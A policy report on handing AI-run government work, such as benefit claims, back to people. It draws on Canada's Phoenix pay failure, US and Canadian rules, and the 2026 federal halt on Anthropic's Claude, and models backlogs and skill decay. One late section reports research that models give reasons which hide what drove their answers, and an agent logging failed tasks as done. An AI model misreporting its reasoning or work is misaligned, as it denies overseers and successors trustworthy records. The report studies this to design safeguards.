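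By then many of the people who could have helped had gone. More than 700 advisers had received notice in October 2014, well over a year before the launch, and many found other jobs before their posts closed. The centre inherited the work they left unfinished.

The government eventually had to hire advisers again. In testimony published by the Senate of Canada, a department official mentioned more than 250 in satellite offices across the country. In November 2017 the auditor general told a parliamentary hearing that rehiring had taken the number of advisers above the original 1,200 (openparliament.ca, 2017). This might have been predicted from the workload, since the 46 departments had 184,000 pay files and, at 150 files per adviser, needed about 1,230 advisers.

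Even that did not clear the backlog quickly. More than 233,000 transactions were still outstanding in September 2025, as the government prepared to replace Phoenix, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026).

### Which cause did the damage?

The department in charge of Canada's Phoenix project first thought that many of the errors came from employees, managers and advisers who did not understand how to use the software. By January 2017 it accepted that the causes were more complicated. The 2018 audit blamed the project's managers and a lack of independent oversight. In May 2026 officials told MPs that the government had underestimated how hard it would be to change the staff and the software together (Government of Canada, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2026). The government's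 *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* adds that the project "reduced capacity too early", meaning it let advisers go before it could do without them.

These explanations are compatible, but they don't show how much harm each cause did. Canada came close to being able to find out, because another 55 departments kept about 800 advisers of their own and moved to Phoenix at the same time as Miramichi. Data from those departments, together with the figures from before the launch, could have completed this table.

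| | Old software | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly experienced advisers | 184 files each, before the move to Miramichi | The 55 departments that kept their advisers: no comparable figure |
| Many new advisers | About 150 files each at Miramichi | Miramichi after the launch: a backlog of 494,534 requests by June 2017 |

The left-hand column suggests how much worse the work went with new staff when the software stayed the same. The top row would have shown how much worse it went with new software when the staff stayed the same, but the auditors could not get backlog figures for the 55 departments. They looked closely at two of those departments, and both struggled to get correct information into Phoenix on time, so experienced staff had trouble with it too. Without backlog figures, nobody can say whether they had half as much trouble as the newcomers or nearly as much.

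Some of the damage clearly had nothing to do with anyone's knowledge. After the launch, officials discovered that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors. They therefore shut advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days, regardless of the advisers' experience or the quality of their manuals.

Missing authority is harder to spot because it can look like ignorance. Suppose an aid worker in Jordan had written to the State Department in September 2025 and got no answer. The official who received the message might not have known the rules, or the award might just as easily have been one of the 113 for which the department's records listed no bureau, so that nobody was clearly responsible for replying. In Canada, departments that used the Miramichi centre lost direct access to the pay system. A personnel officer who could see exactly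 what was wrong with a colleague's pay could no longer correct it, and had to submit a request and wait in the queue.

A shortage of staff makes the other problems worse. Newcomers with a light caseload have time to read the manual, ask a question or check a doubtful answer. At Miramichi, advisers already had a third more files than they could manage before Phoenix, and they told auditors of excessive workload and stress. Under those conditions, newcomers may well never open a good manual, and the people who wrote it will be blamed for the effects of a staffing decision.

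These three transfers therefore can't show how much a good set of documents helps. They do suggest that newcomers work slowly for months under rules that are ample for experienced staff, and that planners tend to assume they won't. Canada counted on higher output from the first day at Miramichi and again from the first day of Phoenix.

### A cleaner test

To measure the documents' value, an agency would have to vary them while keeping everything else the same. Suppose the agency that runs the claims office recruits 60 people who have never decided a claim and randomly assigns them to three groups of 20. A fourth group is made up of 20 of its experienced examiners.

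| Group | What the members receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers with the current manual | The manual as it stands, and no other help | How far today's documents take a newcomer |
| Newcomers with an improved manual | The same manual after outsiders have tested it and the authors have filled the gaps | What better documents add |
| Newcomers with help | The improved manual, and an experienced examiner who answers questions | What people still know that the manual lacks |
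| Experienced examiners | Their usual materials | The standard that the newcomers have to reach |

Everyone would decide copies of the same past claims, so a bad decision would not harm a real claimant. The agency would make sure that the software worked, logins were ready on the first morning and each person had the same number of claims. It would also have to remove the original decisions from the files, or the newcomers could copy them.

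The agency would record how many claims each person decided a day and how many of those decisions matched the final result after any appeal. The trial should run for several months, because all three groups of newcomers might do equally badly in the first two weeks, and the better manual could start to help only in the second month, once they knew enough to use it.

If output typically varied between newcomers by about five claims a day, the agency could expect to detect a gap of four or five claims between two groups of 20, but would probably miss a gap of two. Repeating the test with later recruits would help it detect smaller gaps.

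An agency that is also replacing its software would need one more comparison. Two weeks before Phoenix went live, the consulting firm Gartner advised the Canadian government to begin with a few departments with simple pay, and to run the old and new systems side by side to catch errors before they affected anyone's pay. Running both systems would also have shown how the same advisers, with the same files, performed on each. The executives in charge launched Phoenix without considering the advice.

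## Existing rules and cases for returning AI-run government work to people

An agency that uses an AI system to decide claims may need to return that work to people if, for example, the system starts making serious mistakes or the agency has a dispute with its supplier. Canadian and US rules require agencies to prepare for parts of this "handback", but mainly by planning how to stop or replace the software. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using one company's AI models, and several agencies replaced them with another company's.

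### How much government work AI does

A handback is easier if people have kept doing most of the work. The claims office could use AI in several ways, and each would leave its examiners with a different amount of practice.

| What the AI does | At the claims office | What the examiners still practise |
|---|---|---|
| Assists officials | It summarises letters and inspection reports | Deciding claims |
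| Decides under review | It proposes a decision, which an examiner can change | Checking decisions |
| Acts alone | It decides the claim and sends the letter | Perhaps only appeals |

Most of the US government's known uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, assisted staff with their work. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about half of the 20 agency lists of AI uses it reviewed for 2025 mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Thousands of State Department employees summarised, drafted and translated documents with a chatbot that ran partly on Claude. A pilot chatbot at NASA helped staff edit documents and understand computer code. The Department of Veterans Affairs went a little further and used Claude to help review and investigate possible cyberattacks.

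The lists understate how much AI the government uses. They leave out the Defense Department, national security and most research, and some entries don't name the model. The Treasury's list omitted Claude, although about 100 Treasury engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products.

The armed forces seem to have relied on Claude more heavily. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, describes Claude's role in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military had used Claude to gather and analyse intelligence, including during operations against Iran, and considered it critical for sorting through vast amounts of information. Analysts could still have made the final judgements, but they might have struggled to sort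 the material by hand.

None of these examples involved an AI system that ran a whole function by itself. Governments may still have such systems, since FedScoop was looking for one company's products and much of the military's work is secret.

Agencies can also come to rely on AI without formally deciding to automate anything. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who paid for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but an agency that hired on that basis would leave each employee with the work of 12 people when the tool disappeared.

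### What Canada requires

Canada has rules for software that makes decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client, whether the system follows fixed rules or uses machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* encourages departments to consider following the directive voluntarily for other AI, such as systems that support policy decisions.

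The directive sorts systems into four levels according to how much harm their decisions could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse. At the lower levels, decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement", while at the upper levels a person must make the final decision.

The department's main fallback duty is to establish "strategies, plans and/or measures to support IT and business continuity management". For all but the lowest-impact systems, it must have recovery strategies and business continuity plans ready "should the automated decision system be unavailable".

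Under that wording, a department could prepare for an unavailable system by keeping a second copy of the software on another server, with no plan for people to take over. The wording also doesn't cover a system that is available but produces wrong results, as Canada's Phoenix pay software did.

The directive also requires training for systems above the lowest level of impact. At the second level, staff need documentation on how the system works. At the third they need courses, and at the highest they need recurring courses with proof of completion. Employees who work with the system are meant "to be able to review, explain and oversee its operations". An examiner might pass such a course by explaining why the software refused a claim, without being able to decide a new one unaided. The two skills overlap, though, so the training may help if the work is returned to people, which the directive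 doesn't mention.

Departments must also document the system's decisions and, at higher impact levels, explain each refusal of a benefit to the client. If examiners had to take over, they could see from these records what the software had decided and why.

The quotations come from the version in force in April 2024. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments that November, so the current wording may differ.

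### American rules on stopping an AI system

The main US rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025). Most of its safeguards apply to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to government programmes. A system that decided relief claims would almost certainly qualify, even if an examiner signed every decision.

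If such a system performs badly, the agency "must have a plan to discontinue its use" until it has fixed the problem. If a use of AI fails to meet OMB's minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following those practices.

OMB doesn't explain what "safely" means. If the claims system were refusing valid claims, switching it off on Friday evening would protect the people it was about to refuse. But if nobody could decide claims on Monday, everyone else in the queue would have to wait.

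The memorandum also requires human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a "fail-safe" that reduces the risk of serious harm. For the claims office, a fail-safe might freeze all payments after a sudden rise in approvals, which would limit the damage but would not get any claims decided.

Operators of the system need periodic training so they can "interpret and act on the AI's output". As in Canada, this training prepares people to work with the software rather than to do the work without it.

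The appeals rule may do more to preserve people's skills. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must, when appropriate, have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency therefore needs some staff who can decide cases themselves, but it may not need many. Suppose the system decides all 1,200 claims a day and refuses 300, and 30 of those claimants appeal. If a reviewer can handle five appeals a day, the office needs six reviewers. If the software then failed, those six could decide 120 ordinary claims a day at the old pace of 20 each, a tenth of the daily claims.

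Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must also compare the expected benefits with its existing way of working, and consider the effects of using or not using AI. This may be the last time anyone has a reason to describe how people do the job. But OMB asks for an assessment of costs and benefits, so any description of the work could be far too brief for a newcomer to follow.

The agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that had dismissed its examiners could truthfully say this, because switching off the software would leave almost nobody to decide claims. So the more an agency depends on a system, the stronger its case for a waiver. OMB limits this danger by requiring a written risk assessment, yearly recertification and a public summary of each waiver.

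The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. An agency's staff could lose their skills just as easily by relying on that kind of software, but the memorandum would not require a plan for switching it off.

### American rules on changing suppliers

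A companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), deals with contracts. It applies when an agency requests bids on or after 30 September 2025 or renews an older contract after that date. It too excludes national security systems.

Contracts must include terms that reduce "vendor lock-in", the risk that "switching vendors could become cost-prohibitive". Possible terms include "requirements for vendor knowledge transfers, data and model portability", and rights to the code and models that the vendor produces for the agency.

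OMB seems to expect another company to receive most of this knowledge. Its list of good practices includes documentation that helps an agency move AI tools "from one vendor to the next". The claims office could go further and require its supplier to teach examiners how the system distinguishes flood damage from neglect. The memorandum neither prevents nor requires this.

The terms may be hard to get. In a review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO said that agencies have long had difficulty obtaining the necessary data rights, monitoring performance and increasing competition.

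OMB also advises agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system. Its examples include a change in cost, in the model's performance or in the supplier's requirements. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on how to transfer data, in what format, and when its access will end. This is sensible advice for an orderly ending, but a bankrupt supplier might be unable to follow the plan.

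The product can also change during the contract. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly. According to the other memorandum, an update can make earlier training or documentation "misleading". If the claims office wrote a guide to its AI system in January, an update in March could make the guide wrong.

Before choosing a supplier, an agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. It must use its own data for independent evaluations, and the supplier should not be able to see that data. OMB asks only for tests of the software, but the claims office could also give the same test cases to a few examiners to see whether they could still do the job.

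| Rule | Document | Trained people | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A continuity plan in case the system is unavailable, except at the lowest level of impact | Staff who can review, explain and oversee the system, at all but the lowest level | The system's data and model, for bias |
| OMB's memorandum on using AI | A plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly | Operators who can interpret and act on its output | The system, before and during use |
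| OMB's memorandum on buying AI | Contract terms against lock-in | No specific requirement | The systems that suppliers offer |

None of these rules directly requires an agency to show that its staff could do the work without the system. But Canada's directive refers departments to wider security rules on continuity planning, which may require more.

An American agency could fill part of the gap through its continuity plan. FEMA's worksheet has lines for systems and external dependencies, where the claims office could list the AI model and its supplier and set a maximum tolerable downtime. But somebody has to know that the agency uses the model. Veterans Affairs obtained Claude through a product from Andesite AI, which used an Amazon cloud service. An official who listed only Andesite would have missed Amazon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

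### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies that needed to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that bars it from defence work.

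Agencies' first responses suggest that few had planned for such an order. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under a deal that cost each agency one dollar a year. It quickly switched off their access and, the following Monday, told its divisions' technology chiefs to start contingency planning by "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives".

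| Organisation | What it used Claude for | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Writing code | Engineers moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tried xAI's Grok |
| State Department | A staff chatbot that used several models | Officials planned to remove Claude |
| Health and Human Services | General help for all staff | Access ended, then returned after a court ruling |
| Office of Personnel Management | A trial of summarising, drafting and decision support | The trial stopped, and the agency expected no effect on its work |
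| Defense Department | Intelligence and analysis, among other things | The newer tools included ChatGPT and Grok |

The Treasury's spokesman said its move to a different assistant had "proceeded easily". That is plausible, because the 100 engineers who had to learn the new one already knew how to code. The State Department had an easier job still, since its chatbot already ran on more than one model.

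Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order. By then the company knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. Another ten had contracts or used its models through other firms. TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* reports that staff at Health and Human Services and elsewhere got back their accounts and earlier conversations. The health department had promised to preserve those records when it shut off access, so its staff could resume where they had stopped.

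On 27 August the same judge ruled for the company again and barred the administration from enforcing its government-wide measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, while the California ruling still protects the company from the broader restrictions (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

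The Pentagon missed its own six-month deadline. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, its technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that it had moved about 90% of the affected classified work. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude widely as recently as the week before it announced that it had stopped. They also described Claude as part of Maven.

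These accounts are hard to reconcile. Michael had reason to present the change as a success, while several of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some worked for contractors. The court case and the war with Iran, which began the day after the order, may have slowed the move. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who now studies AI policy at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

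### When another model takes over

Michael thought it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and he wanted to have several. The Pentagon had already begun to do this on GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

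This protects well against losing one supplier, but it helps much less if all the models make the same kind of mistake or if a court decides that only people may rule on a claim.

Suppose the claims office relied on AI to propose decisions and had cut its examiners from 60 to 15, each approving or changing 80 proposals a day. If the supplier withdrew and the office had another model working within five days, the backlog would reach 6,000 claims at most. If the office could not use AI at all, the 15 examiners would decide 300 claims a day at the old pace, and the backlog would grow by 900 a day. Even if they remembered everything about the job and had an excellent manual, there would be too few of them to keep up.

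The withdrawal of Claude was also only a mild test of whether people could cope without it. Staff at Health and Human Services had used it for less than three months when they lost access. They presumably went back to drafting for themselves or found another tool, and neither would have been difficult after such a short time. It would be much harder to take over a function that software had run for ten years, after most of the people who once did it had retired.

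Canada's Phoenix pay system is a closer precedent, although it was payroll software rather than an AI model. People took over work that the software could not do, but the government first had to hire advisers again.

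## What a handback file would need, and where the model fails

Suppose an AI system has decided 1,200 claims a day for the claims office for ten years. Six experienced examiners remain, and they work on appeals. The agency now has to return the work to people, so it hires 54 newcomers to bring the team back to 60.

A handback file is the set of documents these people would need. Continuity plans, briefing books and desk manuals give a fair idea of what to put in it. But they are written for readers who can reach someone who still does the work, and after ten years of automation there may be almost nobody left who does.

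### What would go in the file

Several recent papers propose parts of such a file. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, calls for a registry of every task the team has delegated to AI. The registry records how much autonomy the system has, why the team delegated the task and how well the system has performed. The framework also requires that the team be able to give any task back to people "without friction or stigma".

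That is more demanding than reversibility in *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), which means that people can correct an error before it does serious harm. The claims office might be able to reverse any single refusal on appeal and still be unable to resume making all 1,200 daily decisions itself.

Other proposals deal with unfinished work. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) attaches a handoff note to each task and keeps it in the audit log. In its example, a customer support team changes shifts, and the arriving lead can read the note beside each task instead of searching through several systems. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a tool for passing work between AI coding agents, separates the raw record of events from decisions and their reasons, open tasks, and a short file for whoever arrives next. This separation would suit people too, because a newcomer needs the short file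 on the first morning and the raw record only when something looks wrong.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a public agency can keep its human capacity while adopting AI only if it treats that capacity as part of the system it maintains. The claims office could do this by keeping a roster of people who can still decide claims.

The table combines these proposals with the rules for handovers between people. Each inference in the last column extends a human practice to a function that AI runs, and nobody appears to have tested it there.

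| Part of the file | What the claims office would include | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Function analysis | Every task the system performs, its error rates, and the staff and equipment the office would need without it | *HAIF* proposes the registry; the analysis without AI is an inference from FEMA's worksheet |
| Human successors | A roster of people who can decide claims, with the date when each last decided one unaided | *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* proposes maintaining capacity; the roster is an inference from devolution plans |
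| Legal authority | Delegations that let people decide claims again, and the events that trigger them | Inference from FEMA's rules on delegations |
| Records | Letters and inspection reports, past decisions with reasons, and a note on each open claim | Proposals in *CHAP* and *ESAA-Conversational* |
| Procedures | A manual for people, with worked examples of difficult claims | Inference from desk manuals |
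| Overlap | People decide some real claims while the system still runs | Inference from overlaps between employees |
| Exercises | The office switches the system off for a week, and people decide the claims | Inference from FEMA's exercises and CISA's advice to practise manual work |

The legal authority to make decisions is easy to overlook. The office may have cancelled its examiners' delegations when it let them go, and its regulations may now assign the first decision to the system. The agency's lawyers could draft a delegation in advance that takes effect whenever the head of the agency suspends the system.

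The procedures would need the most new writing. The office will have plenty of technical documents that an engineer could use to repair the system, such as the model's instructions and test results, but an examiner could not use them to decide whether flood or neglect damaged a wall. The last manual written for human examiners may be ten years old. Somebody would have to keep it up to date for a job that hardly anyone does, and a busy office would probably let this part of the file lapse first.

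The overlap, however, could be permanent. People could decide a random 5% of claims, which would be 60 a day, enough work for three full-time examiners. The office would also learn how often people and the system decided similar claims differently.

### The claims office takes its work back

Even with a complete file, the office would have too few people who know the job. Suppose the newcomers start the morning after the system stops, with working logins and no backlog. Each decides 5 claims a day for the first four weeks, 10 for the next four, 15 for the four after that and then 20, the same as an experienced examiner. The six remaining examiners put their appeals aside and decide 20 claims a day each from the start. This learning curve is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

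| Weeks | Decided by 54 newcomers each day | Decided by 6 experienced examiners each day | Shortfall against 1,200 claims | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 54 × 5 = 270 | 120 | 810 | 810 × 20 days = 16,200 |
| 5–8 | 54 × 10 = 540 | 120 | 540 | 16,200 + 10,800 = 27,000 |
| 9–12 | 54 × 15 = 810 | 120 | 270 | 27,000 + 5,400 = 32,400 |
| 13 onwards | 54 × 20 = 1,080 | 120 | 0 | 32,400 |

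After 12 weeks, 32,400 claims are waiting, as many as arrive in 27 working days. The backlog then stays the same size, because 60 trained examiners decide exactly as many claims as come in. If the office takes claims in order, everyone who applies from then on waits about 27 working days. If each examiner decided two more claims a day, the office would clear the backlog in 270 working days, a little over a year.

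The backlog would pass the office's limit of 6,000 claims much sooner, on the eighth working day. For the first eight weeks, the team would also make fewer than the 800 decisions a day that the office accepts as a minimum in an emergency.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What changes | Largest backlog | Days of intake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32,400 | 27 |
| Newcomers learn twice as fast, so each stage lasts two weeks | 16,200 | 13.5 |
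| Newcomers learn half as fast, so each stage lasts eight weeks | 64,800 | 54 |
| Newcomers never get beyond 15 claims a day | 86,400 after a year, and still growing | 72 |
| The six spend half their time teaching for 12 weeks, but nobody learns faster | 36,000 | 30 |
| The six teach full time, and newcomers learn twice as fast | 19,800 | 16.5 |
| The agency takes eight weeks to hire the newcomers | 75,600 | 63 |

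A manual that halved the learning time would keep 16,200 claims out of the backlog, which would easily justify writing it. But an eight-week delay in hiring would add 43,200, because only the six examiners would be working while 1,200 claims arrived each day. Teaching full time is worthwhile even with so many claims waiting, provided it makes the newcomers learn twice as fast.

The original curve may be too optimistic. At least six months after they started, Canada's new pay advisers still handled about 18% fewer files than the offices they had replaced.

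A trained reserve would help more than anything the newcomers could read. Each newcomer falls short of an experienced examiner by 15 claims a day for four weeks, then by 10, then by 5:

Backlog per newcomer = 20 days × (15 + 10 + 5) = 600 claims

So each practised examiner who takes a newcomer's place keeps 600 claims out of the backlog.

| Practised examiners | Newcomers | Largest backlog | Days of intake |
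|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 32,400 | 27 |
| 20 | 40 | 24,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 12,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 6,000 | 5 |

To keep the backlog within 6,000, the office would need 50 people who could decide claims at full speed on the first morning of a system failure. It can hardly pay 44 extra examiners to stand by, but it could give them other jobs in the agency and have each decide real claims one day in ten. Together they would decide 88 claims a day, about 7% of the total, and cost 4.4 full-time salaries. Nobody knows whether that would be enough practice to keep them at full speed.

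### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The reserve will become less useful each year if it does not practise. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined the results of 457 reports and estimated that people lose half of the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half of the speed they gained after about 13 months. A returning examiner might therefore still work quickly enough to seem competent while making more mistakes.

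Those figures are for skills with a physical component, so they may not apply to claims. But *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an earlier review of 53 articles, found that people lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones. The loss may still be slower than the average suggests. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their improvement in speed and 60% in quality after a year.

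Suppose the 44 people in the reserve haven't decided a claim for over a year and start again at 10 a day, like newcomers in their fifth week. Each would add 300 claims to the backlog, compared with 600 for a complete newcomer. With ten complete newcomers beside them, the backlog would reach 19,200. That is much smaller than the 32,400 if all 54 were newcomers, but over three times as large as it would be if the reserve had kept in practice.

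The six experienced examiners may be rusty too, even though they have worked on claims every day. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) treats doing a task and overseeing it as separate capabilities that need not change together. If 30 of the 300 claimants refused each day appeal, the six see those 30 claims and none of the 900 approvals. After ten years they may be very good at spotting an unfair refusal but poor at spotting a claim the office shouldn't pay. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes the broader point that people can stay formally "in the loop" while their practical ability to take over changes.

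The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from doctors. A Polish study looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, before and after hospitals introduced software that highlights possible growths. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and classes this as a signal from a single study. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the published objections are that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.

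A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The experienced doctors found at least one sizeable polyp in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while the software was on but didn't clearly keep the improvement. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

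In both countries the doctors still held the camera and looked at the screen. Examiners get far less practice when an AI system decides claims alone, so the Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring for the claims office.

Experiments with beginners are more worrying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost the assistant solved 57% of those problems and skipped more of them, while people who had never had it solved 74%. The experiment may have exaggerated the gap, because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the assistant could help weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment, with 585 people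 and a better test of ability at the start, found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%, and no significant difference in skipping.

The session lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants had nothing to gain from a correct answer. Some may have been annoyed to lose the assistant. This is weak evidence about ten years of office work, but it suggests that people can do worse alone after even a short period of help.

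*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more. But they also did better with the assistant than they could alone. A manager who checked only the office's output while the system was running could likewise overestimate what its staff could do without it.

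Learners may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers learned with or without AI. Those who had it understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding faults in code. *When Does AI Augment Work?* points out that junior staff develop their judgement on the routine tasks that are easiest to give to AI. In the claims office, simple claims used to prepare examiners for harder ones, such as the wall damaged by both flood and neglect. After ten years, anyone who learned that way did so long ago, and there is no younger group to replace them.

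### Claims at machine speed

The backlog calculation also assumes that the work hasn't changed since people last did it, which is unlikely. Once each decision costs almost nothing, the agency has good reasons to accept more claims. It might drop the application deadline, invite people to claim again whenever their circumstances change, or cover smaller losses. If 3,000 claims a day arrived, the office would need 150 fully trained examiners. Its 60 examiners, even once fully trained, would fall behind by another 1,800 claims each day.

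The rules may also have grown. Software can apply 40 tests to a claim in a moment, so nobody has had much reason to keep the rules short. An examiner who decides 20 claims in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each. If the longer rules raised that to 48 minutes, even an experienced examiner would decide only 10 claims a day.

Someone who succeeds a human predecessor takes over a workload that one person could manage, or at least was managing. The handback file would need to give the current number of claims and the time a person takes to decide one under today's rules. The office can get the second figure only by timing people.

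Shrinking the job might be cheaper than rebuilding the old workforce. The agency could prepare a simpler set of emergency rules, such as a fixed payment for anyone whose home is uninhabitable, and get legal approval while the system still works. Newcomers could learn two pages of rules much faster than a full manual. Some claimants would get too much or too little, and somebody would have to correct the payments later, but not everyone would have to wait months.

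### Can people rely on what the system wrote?

The office may have a written reason for each of the system's decisions, which number about 300,000 a year. These look like ideal training material, because a newcomer could search for claims with damage from both flooding and neglect and read how the system settled them.

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into a question. The models often gave the answer the hint suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Other experiments found that a model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

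An inspector's stray remark that a house "looks neglected" could work like such a hint. The system might refuse the claim because of the remark but cite a rule on blocked drains. A newcomer who studied the decision would learn the rule on drains, which had played no part in the refusal.

Researchers do not always find this. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one comparison found three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. If this holds for claims, the system's reasons for difficult decisions may be more reliable than its reasons for routine ones, which it could have made without any reasoning. But *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026)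 calls faithfulness an unstable signal, partly because training rewards models for giving reasons that human evaluators find acceptable.

People also write tidy reasons for decisions they made on a hunch. But with 60 examiners, one person's bad habit affects a sixtieth of the decisions, and a colleague may notice that those files look different from the rest. A single AI system could have the same habit in every file, so there would be no files without it to compare against.

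The problem is worse if the agency takes the work back because it no longer trusts the system. The system may also have updated the manual, written the notes on open claims and compiled the list of outstanding work, and whatever made its decisions unreliable could have affected all of these. Even a status that looks honest may be wrong. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) reviewed 16 real tasks that one AI agent delegated to another. Three had failed, but the record showed all three as done.

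The office would therefore need evidence the system could not have altered. Claimants' original letters, inspectors' reports and the Treasury's payment records all come from outside the system. The agency could also store a copy of each decision where the system could not edit it, and print the manual each time a person checked it. Newcomers could then start from the last checked version, even if it was a year old.

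The six experienced examiners could check the system's decisions by taking 300 past claims at random and deciding them again, without looking at the system's decisions or reasons. At 20 claims each a day, this would take two and a half days. If the system had decided 1% of claims wrongly, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The check would show whether newcomers could safely use the decisions as examples, but not why the system made them. It also depends on the six examiners' own judgement, which is one more reason to keep them in practice.

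### What an AI system can do for newcomers

In some ways an AI system is a better predecessor than a person. It can log every decision as it makes it, whereas a human examiner may leave "waiting for the insurer" in a notebook. It can revise the manual on the day a rule changes. It does not resign, guard its knowledge to protect its job, or forget the October audit. If it remains available, it can answer 54 newcomers at once, while each of the six examiners would have to teach nine.

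The system could also tutor newcomers, who could decide old claims, compare their decisions with the system's and ask about the differences. If this halved the learning time without taking the six away from their claims, the largest backlog would fall from 32,400 to 16,200.

There is some evidence that people learn from AI at work. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer service staff who received suggested replies from a system trained on successful conversations. When the system broke down, they still outperformed staff who had never had it, which suggests that they had learned something lasting from the replies. Customer service is closer to office work than a set of fraction problems is, but these staff had kept talking to customers themselves while they used the system.

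How people use the tutor may matter a great deal. In the second fractions experiment, those who mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had an assistant. The participants chose how to use it, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that asking for answers caused the difference. A cautious office could still set up the tutor to withhold its decision until the newcomer has written their own.

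All these advantages depend on why the work is coming back.

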